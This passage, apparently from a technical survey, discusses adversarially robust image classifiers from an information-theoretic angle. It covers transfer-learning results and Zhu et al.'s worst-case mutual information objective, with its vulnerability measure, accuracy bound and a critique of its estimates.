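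They also reconstructed what they call effective images, which are meant to show the details that the classifier uses. To simulate the loss of information, they added weight noise when computing the target representation. In some of the images, green had become a feature of frogs, because the two often occur together in CIFAR-10.

ResNet-18 gave the best reconstructions when it was adversarially trained with a moderate attack budget. With a smaller budget, the network was too irregular to invert, and with a larger one, the reconstructions began to lose detail. This evidence consists of example images and does not include an estimate of I(X;Z).

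Transfer to other tasks also tests what the representation keeps. If robust networks preserve details that their original task didn't need, those details may help with a new one. Terzi and colleagues took ResNet-50 networks trained on one data set and trained a new final layer, along with the normalisation layer before it, on a second data set. They also retrained the entire network. The table gives percentage accuracy on clean images.

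| Original → new task | Final layer, ordinary | Final layer, robust | All layers, ordinary | All layers, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 35.8 | 44.9 | 78.3 | 78.9 |
| CIFAR-10 → house numbers | 36.7 | 58.3 | 96.6 | 96.5 |
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 80.2 | 74.5 | 95.2 | 94.8 |
| ImageNet → CIFAR-10 | 84.7 | 93.8 | 97.1 | 98.0 |
| ImageNet → house numbers | 50.5 | 76.9 | 96.5 | 96.9 |
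| ImageNet → bird species | 53.6 | 35.9 | 64.3 | 51.5 |
| ImageNet → dog breeds | 88.4 | 66.3 | 83.3 | 76.2 |

The robust networks did better when the new images differed greatly from the original ones, and the advantage grew with the measured distance between the data sets. They did worse on similar images and on most tasks that required fine distinctions. The dog comparison favours the ordinary network because those photographs come from ImageNet, but the gap for birds is also large, and retraining every layer did not close it.

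These results suggest that adversarial training makes broad visual features easier for a linear classifier to use and some fine distinctions harder. They don't show that the representation keeps more information overall, since a linear classifier can miss information that is encoded nonlinearly.

Measurements of dimension are also inconclusive, since adversarial training raised the effective number of features in some of Bereska and colleagues' experiments and lowered it in others.

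### Maximising information under attack

The information bottleneck recommends a low I(X;Z). Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020), in *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*, do the opposite and train a representation to keep as much information as possible after an attack. The attacker may move every input by up to ε, which changes the input distribution from X to X′. The encoder g then solves

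max over g of min over X′ of I(X′; g(X′)).

They define representation vulnerability as the largest drop in information that the attacker can cause. For the earlier inputs −3, −1, 1 and 3 and a budget of 0.5, a threshold at 0 gives zero vulnerability because the attacker cannot move any input across it. With the threshold at 0.99, the attacker can move the input 1 across, which leaves 0.81 bits, so the vulnerability is 0.19 bits. This measure distinguishes two networks that the bottleneck objective scores equally, because it also depends on how each network treats inputs between the data points.

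Vulnerability, the largest possible drop in information, still differs from robust accuracy. With the threshold at 0 and a budget of 1.5, the attacker can swap the outputs for the inputs −1 and 1, which cuts accuracy to 50 per cent but leaves the information at 1 bit. Moving only one of these inputs causes the largest drop in information, again 0.19 bits. A vulnerability of 0.19 bits can therefore go with a robust accuracy of either 75 or 50 per cent.

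Zhu and colleagues prove that worst-case information limits robust accuracy. For equally common classes,

robust accuracy ≤ (worst-case information + log 2) / log(number of classes).

With ten classes and 1.08 nats of worst-case information, robust accuracy can be at most 77 per cent. High worst-case information is therefore necessary for high robust accuracy, but not sufficient. A representation that simply copies the input keeps all the information under any attack, yet an ordinary classifier trained on it can still be fragile.

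Zhu and colleagues estimate the information with a second network, as Zhai and Zhang did, and use projected gradient descent to find perturbations that lower the estimate. They trained a 64-number representation of CIFAR-10 images without labels, then trained a small classifier on it with labels. The table gives accuracy in per cent for this representation and for one trained in a similar way on clean images only. The perturbations have an l-infinity budget of 8/255.

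| Representation | Classifier | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum information, clean inputs | Ordinary | 58.8 | 0.2 |
| Maximum information, clean inputs | Adversarially trained | 29.8 | 15.1 |
| Maximum worst-case information | Ordinary | 62.5 | 14.1 |
| Maximum worst-case information | Adversarially trained | 52.3 | 31.5 |
| Trained with labels throughout | Ordinary | 86.3 | 0.1 |
| Trained with labels throughout | Adversarially trained | 70.7 | 40.5 |

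Maximising information on clean inputs gave almost no robustness. Adding the attack during training raised robust accuracy from 0.2 to 14.1 per cent, even with an ordinary classifier, so the gain came from training the representation to withstand perturbations, not from high information alone. The method is effectively adversarial training without labels. It fell short of fully supervised adversarial training, especially on MNIST, where it reached 60.6 per cent against 95.7. The CIFAR-10 attack used only seven steps, so a stronger attack might lower the CIFAR-10 figures.

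Zhu and colleagues also found that supervised networks with lower representation vulnerability generally lost less accuracy under attack. They estimated that the class-score layer held up to 1.75 nats of information about clean inputs in robust networks, compared with at most 1.25 in ordinary ones. Taken at face value, these estimates would mean that robust networks can compress their inputs less than ordinary ones do.

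However, the estimates for ordinary networks are too low. A classifier that is right 86.3 per cent of the time on ten equally common classes, as the small ordinary network was, must carry at least 1.60 nats about the label, and so at least that much about the input. The estimate for robust networks may be higher only because the information in their class scores was easier to detect. The calculated limits on robust accuracy are also unreliable, because a representation that carries more information than estimated could support higher accuracy.
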